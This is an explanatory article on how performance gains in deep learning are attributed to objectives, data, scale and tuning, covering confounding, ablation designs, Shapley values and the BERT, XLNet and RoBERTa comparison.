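# Attributing progress in deep learning to its causes: objectives, scale, training data and tuning

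## What a reported gain is made of

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers, has produced a long run of better image classifiers, translators and language models since about 2012. Most of them were introduced in a paper or technical report along with a reason for the improvement, such as a new architecture or a new way of training. A model can be better even if the stated reason is wrong, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. Anyone who wants to build on it has to know which of those differences caused the improvement.

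### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a coded stretch of text, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce a prediction. The prediction depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers that usually start out random and are then adjusted by training. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), language models have anywhere from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

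The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to make as small (or as large) as possible. For an image classifier it is typically the error on photographs that people have labelled; for most language models it is the error in guessing the next word of a text from the words before it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a two-part cycle. First, the network makes predictions for a small batch of examples, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong they were. Then an algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to determine whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. The optimizer, which is the rule for updating parameters, adjusts them accordingly, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The cycle then repeats with the next batch. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, one full pass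 over the data takes twenty updates.

The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses and that training does not learn. If the learning rate is too high, the loss may never settle, and if it is too low, the run ends before the network has learned much. Researchers mostly find good settings by trying them, and each trial is a training run, so careful tuning takes computing power. Scores also vary slightly by chance, depending on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The recipe is everything that researchers fix before a run: the objective, architecture, data, size, optimizer, hyperparameters and length of training.

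Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts words across an enormous body of text and picks up grammar, facts and much else. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage that uses examples of the model's intended task, such as answering questions. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a large language model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. So if a new model is also bigger than the old one, or trained for longer, that difference is a known cause of improvement, separate from the new idea.

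To find out whether a network has learned something general, researchers test it on examples it has not seen. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, explains why this takes three separate sets of data. The training set is used to adjust the parameters. Researchers use the validation set to choose among variants, such as ten learning rates. They use the test set only for the final score, because the best of many variants often leads partly by luck, which does not carry over to new data. The notes describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests, who gradually slipped into fitting the public test set. They reached second place on the public leaderboard, then dropped below one of the available baselines when the organisers ranked the entries on a second test set.

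A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that a whole field shares. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, served as a benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s.

### One number, several differences

Karl and colleagues (2024), in a position paper on empirical machine learning, observe that many publications examine a method, often a new one, and then demonstrate its performance on relevant problems. The results usually appear in a table, with one row for the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, and another for the new method, which has a higher score. The researchers then credit the difference to what is new in the method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can establish, describes outperforming the state of the art on a benchmark as the main way to justify a new algorithm.

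Two models compared in a results table can differ in any part of how they were built and trained. The new model may have a different objective, architecture or optimizer, more parameters, more or cleaner text, or more training steps. Its developers may have tried fifty hyperparameter settings for it and one for the baseline. The measurement can also differ if they copied the baseline's score from an older paper that ran the test another way. When models train on a large part of the internet, outsiders rarely know how much of the training text resembled the test. Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a worse model may score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test.

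A reader who sees only the scores can learn little about what caused a gain. For example, suppose a paper proposes a new training objective and reports a gain of four points. The list below shows that result together with details that might appear in an appendix.

| | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | old | new |
| Training text | 10 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 300,000 |
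| Hyperparameter settings tried | 1 | 50 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 80.0% | 84.0% |

Make the generous assumption that the four changes have separate effects which simply add up. Write *o* for the effect of the objective, *d* for the data, *s* for the extra steps and *h* for the tuning. Then the table gives the reader

*o* + *d* + *s* + *h* = 4.0

and nothing more: one equation with four unknowns. The authors' reading, *o* = 4 and the rest zero, satisfies it. So does *o* = 0 with *d* = 2, *s* = 1 and *h* = 1. So does *o* = −1 with *d* = 2.5, *s* = 1.5 and *h* = 1, in which case the authors would have reached 85% by keeping the old objective, and the published scores would look exactly the same.

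Four changes, each either made or not made, allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 recipes. The paper ran two. If the question is what the objective did, the most useful missing run is the old objective with the new data, the new training length and the same care in tuning. A score of 80 there would give the objective all four points, a score of 84 would give it none, and 83 would give it one, at least in that setting. (The answer can change with the setting, because one change may help only in the presence of another; researchers call this an interaction.)

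This problem is an example of confounding, in which two or more causes change together, so a comparison cannot separate their effects. Rerunning both recipes with ten random seeds each would give a more precise estimate of the four-point gap, but it would not show how much each cause contributed.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that improve themselves, formalizes this last point. It splits such a system into a solver, which does the tasks, and an improver, which makes the solver better. If the gains grow from round to round, the improver may have got better at improving, or the solver may have reached a state in which gains come easily. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected gain when improver *I* works on a solver in state *s*. In an ordinary run the two change together, so each state *s* is paired with a single improver, φ(*s*). Researchers can then measure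 *g* only at the pairs (*s*, φ(*s*)), however many runs they carry out and wherever they start. To learn whether the solver or the improver is responsible for the growth, they have to break the pairing and run an old improver on a new solver.

It follows that researchers should change exactly one thing per experiment, which is an old rule in the laboratory sciences. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI agents, includes the rule as a commandment because agents break it. After a successful experiment, an agent is often inclined to combine the successful change with a new idea in the next run, and then nobody can tell which of them changed the score.

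A confounded gain can still be real. Benchmarks have been fairly good at ranking models. Hardt reports that researchers built ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But a reliable ranking does not explain why one model is better than another.

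### The complaints of 2018

Practitioners had long known this in general terms, but it became a public argument in December 2017. Accepting a prize at NIPS (the field's largest conference, now NeurIPS), Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing stock of tricks that work but that few people understand. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) records the speech and the objection of Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning. LeCun compared keeping to methods that theory already explains to searching for lost keys where the light is good.

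In 2018, Rahimi joined D. Sculley and colleagues in a short position paper, "Winner's Curse?". It shifted the complaint from missing theory to careless experiments, which LeCun's reply does not address. Sculley and colleagues argued that empirical rigour had not kept up with the pace of results, and blamed much of this on a culture that rewards beating the last paper's score over understanding. The title borrows a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

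Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) gave a fuller statement that July in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They listed four faults: authors present speculation as explanation, fail to identify the sources of their empirical gains, use mathematics to impress, and choose words that promise too much. Lipton and Steinhardt took several of their bad examples from their own papers.

The second fault Lipton and Steinhardt described is that authors too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations (runs that remove one part to see what it contributed), when only one of the tweaks may be responsible for the result. This makes the paper look like more work than it was and leads readers to conclude that they need every tweak. Their main example was a study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, which found that a series of gains in language modelling credited to new architectures came from better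 hyperparameter tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt also proposed that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted a sloppier version of the same paper. For example, a paper might report that one simple idea worked and two others failed. If its authors had combined all three ideas without testing them separately, the score would have been the same and the paper would have seemed to contribute more.

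Lipton and Steinhardt took the objections to their recommendations seriously. The 2012 ImageNet paper that set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. Yet the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations was perhaps not worth the delay to the field. Some readers of their drafts went further and suggested that the field may reach the truth sooner with a fast, messy literature than with a slow, clean one. Lipton and Steinhardt answered that most of what they asked for takes a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies. That reply was fair for the academic models of 2018, but it is weaker for a large language model, because repeating the full pretraining run costs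 as much as the first run.

### Why the credit goes astray

Developers of language models still often claim novelties without reporting a controlled test of them, despite earlier complaints. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 on language models with downloadable weights. Twenty-eight of the reports contained claims of novelty in architecture or training, 73 in all. Only 19 of the claims, about a quarter, came with a controlled comparison, with and without the new part, at the same model size, data and number of tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had no comparison. Türkoğlu found no clear trend over the years. Language models coded the reports and no human has yet checked the results, so the exact counts may shift. Some teams may also have run tests that they left out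 of their reports.

Part of the explanation is what the field rewards. Lipton and Steinhardt noted that peer review favors technical novelty, and better tuning does not sound novel. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, add that the top conferences give little recognition to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, and studies of where someone else's gain came from often do neither. Authors also have a conflict of interest over the baseline. Smerity's essay *Backing off towards simplicity* describes the baseline as an afterthought on which authors fear to spend equal time, since any improvement to it reduces their own contribution. Pressure also comes from the press and from investors, who have sometimes funded a startup on the strength of a single paper. How much each of these pressures contributes is guesswork.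 Lipton and Steinhardt headed their own account of causes "speculation", and Türkoğlu also offers incentives as a conjecture.

A company that can afford one more large training run has an obvious reason to spend it on a better model rather than a controlled experiment. Tests on smaller models are cheaper, though a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Such tests are feasible. OLMoE, which introduces an open language model, makes four claims of novelty and backs each with a controlled comparison.

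Secrecy then stops outsiders from filling the gap. To run the missing experiment, another laboratory needs the original data or a close copy, but Türkoğlu judged that only 2 of the 40 reports described the data mixture well enough to rebuild it. That number is the least reliable in the study, because the AI coders agreed poorly on that item. Twelve reports gave the computing power used, and one of those also gave the data mixture and the token count.

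The reason a model is better matters little to someone who only wants to use it, but misidentifying that reason harms research. If the four points in the invented table came from extra data, a laboratory that adopts the new objective gains nothing, and a dozen follow-up papers may refine a component that never helped. The part that did help, perhaps a tuning procedure in an appendix, goes unnoticed, which is what Lipton and Steinhardt regretted about the language-modelling gains. Corrections are slow because conferences have had no regular place for them. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes to create one, but relies partly on anecdote because peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication is so scarce. A similar problem had already appeared in search-engine research, where Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of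 published improvements in 2009 and found that researchers had kept beating the same weak baselines while the gains did not accumulate.

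## How credit is divided among several changes, and why the shares need not add up

The effects of several changes often don't add up. The example of the invented paper with a four-point gain assumed that they do, and that each change has an effect of its own. When this assumption fails, the question "how many points did the new objective contribute?" has several correct answers, even for someone who has run every possible experiment and measured every score exactly.

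Suppose a new recipe differs from the old one by *k* changes, and call the full set of changes *N*. For any subset *S* of *N*, let *v*(*S*) be the score of the old recipe with only the changes in *S* applied. Then *v*(∅) is the old recipe's score, *v*(*N*) is the new one's, and the gain to explain is *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅).

In a hypothetical example, the old recipe scores 80. A new objective alone raises the score to 82, new data alone raises it to 84, and both together raise it to 85, so there are five points to divide between the two changes.

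### Five designs for one gain

The most direct experiment adds one change to the old recipe and measures the gain, *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅). Changing the objective alone adds 2 points, and changing the data alone adds 4. These gains sum to 6 points, but the whole gain is only 5.

Most ablation tables, including the one published with XLNet, a language model from 2019, start from the new recipe instead. Researchers remove one change at a time and measure how far the score falls, *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls this leave-one-out. Removing the new objective lowers the score from 85 to 84, and removing the new data lowers it from 85 to 82. The objective is therefore credited with 1 point and the data with 3, which together are one point short of the total gain of 5.

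Researchers can also add the changes in sequence and credit each one with the rise it produces. These credits always sum to 5 points, because the scores in between cancel out, but each change's share depends on the order. If the objective goes in first, it earns 2 points and the data earn 3. If the data go in first, they earn 4 and the objective earns 1. The scores give no reason to prefer either order, so researchers who want to promote the objective can double its credit by adding it first.

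When changes are added in sequence, dividing the credit requires the score after each one. *DAGLoop* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, considers a change that works only once another is in place, and shows that the scores of the old and complete recipes are not enough to tell even whether the later change helped or hurt. If the score rose from 80 to 85, the first change alone may have brought it to 83, in which case the later change added 2 points, or to 87, in which case the later change removed 2.

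With enough computing power, researchers can train all 2^*k* combinations, a design that statisticians call a full factorial. It reveals the interaction directly:

*v*(both) − *v*(objective) − *v*(data) + *v*(neither) = 85 − 82 − 84 + 80 = −1

The two changes together are worth one point less than the sum of their separate effects. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on a recommendation system, applies this formula to three changes. The researchers trained each of the eight recipes independently on the same total budget. The formula gives the interaction between two of the changes twice, once with the third present and once without it. Testing a fourth change in every combination would have doubled the number of recipes to sixteen, so the researchers added it only to the best and most informative of the eight.

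A full factorial describes the gain completely (2 for the objective, 4 for the data, −1 for the pair) but does not say who should bear the −1. For that, researchers have borrowed the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. It is the average of what a change adds over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = (1/*k*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

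The sum runs over all *k*! orders, and *P* is the set of changes that come before *i* in each. With two changes there are two orders, so the objective gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and the data gets (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) equivalently describes the Shapley value as splitting every interaction equally among the changes involved. Here the interaction is −1, so the objective gets 2 − 0.5 and the data gets 4 − 0.5.

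The Shapley value is attractive because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares sum to the total, a change that never affects the score gets nothing, interchangeable changes get equal shares, and if the score is the sum of two scores, each change's share is the sum of its shares of those two. These are conditions of fairness, though, and a share that meets them need not match any measured gain. Adding the objective gains 2 points in one recipe and 1 in the other, so its share is the average, 1.5, which is not the result of either experiment.

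| Design | Objective + data, scores 80, 82, 84, 85 | Objective + data, scores 80, 84, 84, 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Add one to the old recipe | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Remove one from the new recipe | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Sequence, objective first | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Sequence, data first | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

### Redundant parts and dependent parts

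In the right-hand column of the table, either change alone raises the score from 80 to 84, and adding the other brings no further gain. A leave-one-out table therefore shows a loss of zero for each change, and a reader who concludes that neither matters and removes both will lose all four points.

Something like this may have happened in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), which presents a network that labels land use in images. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 on the overlap between predicted and true areas. Removing each of its four components separately lowered the score by amounts that total 0.0284, less than a third of the full model's 0.0925 lead over the bare network. The researchers concluded that the components overlap and compensate for one another. However, they ran each recipe only once and never trained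 their model with all four components disabled, so some of the lead may have come from elsewhere.

Adding up the drops in an ablation table can also overstate the total gain. Suppose two changes work only as a pair, so that a model scores 80 with neither change, 80 with either one alone, and 84 with both. Removing either change from the full model lowers the score by 4 points, so the drops add up to 8 points even though the total gain is 4.

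When two changes have interaction *I*, the losses from removing each one sum to the total gain plus *I*, and the gains from adding each one alone sum to the total gain minus *I*. So if the single effects sum to more than the total gain, the changes depend on each other if the effects were measured by removal, but duplicate each other if they were measured by addition.

Whether two changes interact can also depend on the units. In the running example, the new objective alone cuts the error rate from 20% to 18%, a reduction of one tenth, and the new data alone cut it from 20% to 16%, a reduction of one fifth. If these proportions multiplied, the combined error rate would be 20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4%, for a score of 85.6. Adding the two gains in points would give 86, so the same result is an interaction of −0.4 when measured in points and no interaction when measured by proportional cuts in error.

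### A predicted 21.7× and a measured 7.9×

Studies of training efficiency usually multiply the gains from separate improvements. They measure each one as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improved recipe cuts the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If one improvement halves the computing power needed and another cuts it to a third, the usual assumption is that both together cut it to a sixth.

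Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They started from a small modern version with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older part at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Restoring an older activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) multiplied the computing needed by 1.17, and restoring an older way of encoding word positions multiplied it by 1.44. Normalising the signals after each layer's main operation instead of before it multiplied it by 1.87.

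They then built a "Retro" Transformer, roughly the 2017 design, by reverting four parts at once. Multiplying the single estimates predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55× as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33×. They made the same comparison with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The product of the single gains was 21.7×, and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are too high by about the same factor because the 21.7× is the product of the same four gains and the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer.

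Each single gain was measured by removing one change, so a sum larger than the total suggests that the changes depend on each other, rather than diminishing returns, where each new change does part of another's work. Gundlach and colleagues also explain it this way, with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine may run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits. Judging a century of engine design by that test would exaggerate the progress.

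The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves that the researchers fitted across many model sizes. When they used individual training runs instead, as they had for the single gains, the four changes together were worth 2.7×. By that comparison, multiplying the single gains overstates the combined gain by about a third rather than by more than 100%.

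### Retuning, and what it costs

Suppose the researchers in the running example chose their learning rate for the full recipe and keep it when they remove the new objective. The old objective may need a different rate. If the score drops to 82 with the inherited rate when 84 was possible, they will credit the objective with 3 points instead of 1, although two of those points come from the learning rate. Errors of this kind always make removals look more harmful than they are, so researchers who run several badly tuned ablations can mistake the effect of poor tuning for dependence between the parts.

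The remedy is to define *v*(*S*) as the best score that a recipe can reach after tuning, with the same tuning budget for every *S*. Wever and colleagues use a related definition to measure how much tuning itself improves the score. Their *v*(*S*) is the best score obtainable by tuning the hyperparameters in *S* and leaving the rest at their defaults. Gundlach and colleagues retuned each ablated model lightly, trying three learning rates and going further only if the best one was not the default. They warn that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the differences they measured. They cite the case of plain stochastic gradient descent, which researchers long thought inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found a very small gap with the right settings.

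Equal tuning multiplies the bill. Take six changes, 20 hyperparameter settings for each recipe and 3 random seeds for each setting:

- All combinations: 2⁶ = 64 recipes, and 64 × 20 × 3 = 3,840 training runs.
- One-at-a-time removal: the full recipe and six ablated ones, and 7 × 20 × 3 = 420 training runs.

Exact Shapley values also need all 3,840 runs, because they average over every order of adding the changes, and together those orders include every combination. A single order takes 420 runs, the same as the removals. Tuning with one seed and repeating only the best setting with two more reduces these totals to 1,408 and 154, at some risk of picking a setting that was merely lucky.

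A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations of changes, instead of all of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested eight of the sixteen combinations of four aids for an AI agent: none of the aids, each of the six pairs, and all four. This choice separates the effect of each aid from the interactions between any two, but it mixes the pairwise interactions with one another, so the interaction of the first two aids can't be distinguished from that of the last two. The paper also had to add a run for the combination that its results predicted to be best, because that combination had three aids and so was not among the eight.

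Measuring an interaction also takes more seeds than measuring a simple difference, because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three seeds per recipe give a standard error of about 0.4 for a difference and 0.6 for an interaction. The interaction of −1 in the running example would then be hard to tell from chance.

### Tools from a cheaper field

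Much of the formal work on these questions comes from research on solvers, which are programs for hard logical and planning problems. A solver can have dozens of settings, but a run takes seconds or minutes, so researchers could do experiments that would be infeasible for a large language model.

Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, measured which changes mattered after an automatic tuner had altered many settings at once. Their procedure starts from the old configuration, tries each remaining change on its own, keeps the best and repeats until it reaches the new configuration. For *p* changes, this means testing up to *p*(*p* + 1)/2 configurations, or 21 for six changes, each on every test problem. The tuner had changed 21 settings of SPEAR, a solver for logical formulas, and cut its average running time (with a heavy penalty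 for failures) from 570 seconds to 1.3. One setting, the rule for choosing which variable to try next, accounted for 99.92% of the improvement. In each of the five cases they studied, between one and four settings accounted for more than 95% of the improvement.

The procedure still makes the changes one at a time, in an order chosen greedily. If two changes are redundant, the one made first gets all the credit, so Fawcett and Hoos ran the procedure in both directions, from old to new and from new to old.

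Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, used functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) to split the variation in performance across the whole space of possible settings into a part due to each setting alone, a part due to the interaction of each pair, and so on. There were too many combinations to try them all, so they fitted a statistical model to existing runs and analysed its predictions. For a program that finds topics in text, the batch size alone explained 65% of the variation, and its interaction with one other setting explained a further 18%. Across 16 pairings of solver and benchmark, single settings together explained between 20% and 88% of the variation, and pairwise interactions explained up to 45%.

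Explaining the variation across all configurations is a different question from explaining the difference between two recipes. For SPEAR on the same kind of problem, Hutter and colleagues attributed 76% of the variation to the separate effects of all the settings combined, while Fawcett and Hoos attributed nearly all of the difference between two configurations to one setting. Fawcett and Hoos suspect that this setting matters much more among good configurations than among all possible ones, most of which nobody would want to use.

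Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) introduced Shapley values to the field in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*. They objected that leave-one-out penalises solvers with similar strengths even when at least one of them is essential. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the point with three problems and four solvers. Solver 1 handles problems *x* and *y*, solver 2 only *x*, solver 3 only *y*, and solver 4 only *z*. Leave-one-out credits them with 0, 0, 0 and 1, as if the first three were useless, while their Shapley values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

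But suppose that solvers 2 and 3 came out in 2015 and solver 1 a year later. By then *x* and *y* were already solved, so solver 1 made no advance. Kotthoff and colleagues therefore average only over orders that respect the dates, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. In the random-formula track of a solver competition held between 2007 and 2014, a 2014 entry called dimetheus ranked first by the ordinary Shapley value but ninth by the version that respects the dates, because strong early solvers could already solve many of the same problems. The dated version is better for tracing historical progress, though the ordinary one is better for assembling the best set of solvers today.

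The same restriction would work for training recipes in which one change requires another, since an order that puts the dependent change first describes a model nobody can build. The calculation, however, would take much more compute. A group of solvers scores as well on a problem as its best member, so Kotthoff and colleagues could compute every combination from the individual results in seconds on a laptop. Scoring a combination of training changes requires training a new model.

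### Where the counting starts

All of these calculations depend on a list of changes that someone has to choose. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares progress in models with progress in data between 2019 and 2025. It groups new optimizers, position encodings, normalisation and other changes under models, and larger web scrapes with better filtering under data. This division is sensible, but a different one could change the shares. In the redundant example, the objective and the data get 2 points each. If the data is instead listed as two changes, collection and filtering, which help only together, the objective's Shapley value rises to 2.67 and collection and filtering get 0.67 each, although no model has changed.

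The credit a change receives also depends on which old recipe is chosen as the baseline. A laboratory that already uses the new data starts from 84, and every design in the table then credits the objective with 1 point, because it is the only change left to add. A laboratory that starts from 80 can truthfully report 2 points for the same objective. Wever and colleagues note that the choice of baseline strongly affects the explanation. In the analysis by Hutter and colleagues, single settings explained 55% of the overall variation in performance on one set of problems for CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, but only 5% of the improvements over the default configuration, because the settings that mattered most were best left at their defaults.

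The right starting point depends on who is asking, so more runs will not settle it. A team deciding whether to adopt a method needs its own current recipe as the reference, while someone writing a history of the field needs an old one. The two references can give completely different results. In the extrapolations of Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of the same series of models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against a standard modern Transformer.

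## BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa: a new objective mixed with more data and longer training

Between October 2018 and January 2020, three language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, overtook one another on the same benchmarks. BERT and XLNet each introduced a new training objective. RoBERTa kept most of BERT's objective but was trained for longer on more text, and it beat the published scores of both. The XLNet team then copied RoBERTa's training settings and moved ahead again. The developers published many of the extra runs needed to separate the causes, which supply much of the evidence that was missing in the invented four-point example.

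### Three objectives

All three models turn a passage into numbers that a later stage can use, for example to classify the passage or find an answer in it. Two earlier models, ELMo and OpenAI's GPT, learned by predicting the next word, which lets a network use the words on only one side of each position. ELMo joined two such networks, one for each direction. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) replaced this objective with masked word prediction, in which the network predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. Because the blank marker used for masking never appears in the model's later tasks, it replaces only 80% of the chosen tokens. Another 10% are replaced with random tokens, and the remaining 10% are left unchanged.

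BERT had a second objective, next-sentence prediction. Each training input joined two spans of text, and the network had to predict whether the second span followed the first in the original text. It did in half the inputs, and in the rest it came from somewhere else in the collection. Devlin and colleagues added this objective for tasks that depend on how two sentences relate, such as answering a question about a passage.

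Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected that BERT predicts each hidden word without regard to the other hidden words. Their example is the sentence "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. BERT's training then maximises

log *p*(New | is a city) + log *p*(York | is a city)

while XLNet's maximises

log *p*(New | is a city) + log *p*(York | New, is a city)

Suppose "New York is a city" and "Los Angeles is a city" are equally common in a collection of text, and nothing else in it ends in "is a city". With BERT's objective, a model can at best learn to give each first word a probability of ½ and each second word a probability of ½. Multiplying these gives "New York" a probability of ¼, the same as "New Angeles". With XLNet's objective, the prediction of the second word depends on the first, so "New York" has a probability of ½ × 1 = ½ and "New Angeles" has a probability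 of zero.

XLNet draws a random order in which to predict the words, such as "is, a, city, New, York", and predicts each one from those that come before it in that order. The words keep their places in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. For a text of *T* words *x*₁ to *x*_T, the permutation objective is to maximise the average, over all orders *z*, of

log *p*(*x*_z₁) + log *p*(*x*_z₂ | *x*_z₁) + … + log *p*(*x*_z_T | all words earlier in the order)

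Any word can come before any other in some prediction order, so XLNet learns to use the context on both sides of a word, as BERT does, but without blank markers. It predicts only about the last sixth of the words in each order, because words with little context before them are hard to guess and slow training.

The new objective required changes to the network. To predict a word, the network must use the word's position but not the word itself, so Yang and colleagues gave it two parallel sets of internal representations, one that includes the word at each position and one that leaves it out. They also built it on Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer that keeps a memory of the preceding stretch of text.

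### What BERT had changed already

BERT differed from GPT in model size, training data and batch size as well as in its objectives. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT. It beat GPT by an average of 7.0 points on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, with one faulty task left out of the average. BERT-Base, which Devlin and colleagues built to match GPT's size, beat GPT by 4.5 points, but it also trained on four times as much text, in batches four times as large.

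Devlin and colleagues listed these differences in an appendix and ran a test to rule them out as the main cause of BERT's lead over GPT. They trained a left-to-right version of BERT-Base on the same text as BERT and scored it on MNLI, a GLUE task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 84.4% for the full BERT-Base, 83.9% without next-sentence prediction, and 82.1% when next-word prediction also replaced masked-word prediction. They concluded that most of the lead came from BERT's objectives and its use of context on both sides of a word. But they used BERT's hyperparameters for every version, which may have put the older objective at a disadvantage.

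In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) later trained models with the older objectives, using BERT's text and architecture and a similar amount of tuning. The original ELMo had scored more than 8 points below BERT on GLUE, while their version scored 1.2 points below, at 76.8 against 78.0. They attribute the improvement to the larger body of text, the Transformer and fine-tuning the whole network. Their ELMo has twice BERT's parameters because it uses a full-size network for each direction, so the gap might be wider at equal size.

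### The same benchmark under eight recipes

XLNet-Large and BERT-Large are about the same size, and Yang and colleagues presented XLNet's 3.2-point lead on MNLI as the result of a direct comparison. But XLNet-Large had trained on 126 gigabytes of text, nearly ten times as much as BERT. It also processed four times as many sequences (stretches of up to 512 tokens), training for 500,000 steps with batches of 2,048, while BERT trained for a million steps with batches of 256.

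In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) gave BERT similar advantages. They kept BERT-Large's architecture and masked word prediction but dropped next-sentence prediction. They raised the batch size to about 8,000 and used full-length sequences throughout. They also chose new words to hide each time a sequence came up, whereas BERT had reused ten fixed choices, and they enlarged the vocabulary, which added about 20 million parameters.

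| Model | Main objective | Text | Sequences seen (BERT = 1) | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | masked words | 13 GB | 1 | 86.6% |
| XLNet-Large | permutation | 13 GB | 1 | 88.4% |
| XLNet-Large | permutation | 126 GB | 4 | 89.8% |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 16 GB | 3 | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 160 GB | 3 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 160 GB | 10 | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa | masked words | 160 GB | 16 | 90.2% |
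| XLNet-Large, RoBERTa's hyperparameters | permutation | 126 GB | 16 | 90.8% |

The 13 and 16 gigabyte figures refer to the same collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and probably differ because each team cleaned the text differently. When XLNet is trained on this collection, its lead over BERT shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.8, so nearly half of the original lead came with the extra text and training. Yang and colleagues later made the comparison stricter by using the best of three BERT variants, including one without next-sentence prediction, as the baseline. That raised BERT's score to 87.3% and cut XLNet's lead to 1.1 points. XLNet still did better than BERT on all eleven tasks tested, by 0.4 to 7.2 points.

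RoBERTa reached 89.0% when trained on BERT's text, higher than XLNet's score with the same text. Liu and colleagues describe this result as controlling for training data, but the amount of training differed. RoBERTa trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 8,192 sequences, or 819 million sequences in total, about three times BERT's 256 million. BERT also used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of its steps. If BERT's batches held 256 sequences throughout, RoBERTa processed nearly ten times as many tokens.

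The 2.4-point gap between BERT-Large and the first RoBERTa row is therefore the joint result of at least six changes. Liu and colleagues tested some of them separately on the smaller BERT-Base, holding the amount of training fixed, and none changed MNLI accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Dropping next-sentence prediction and its paired inputs raised accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%. Fresh masking lowered it from 84.3% to 84.0%. Batches of about 2,000 raised it from 84.7% to 85.2%, but batches of about 8,000 gave 84.6%.

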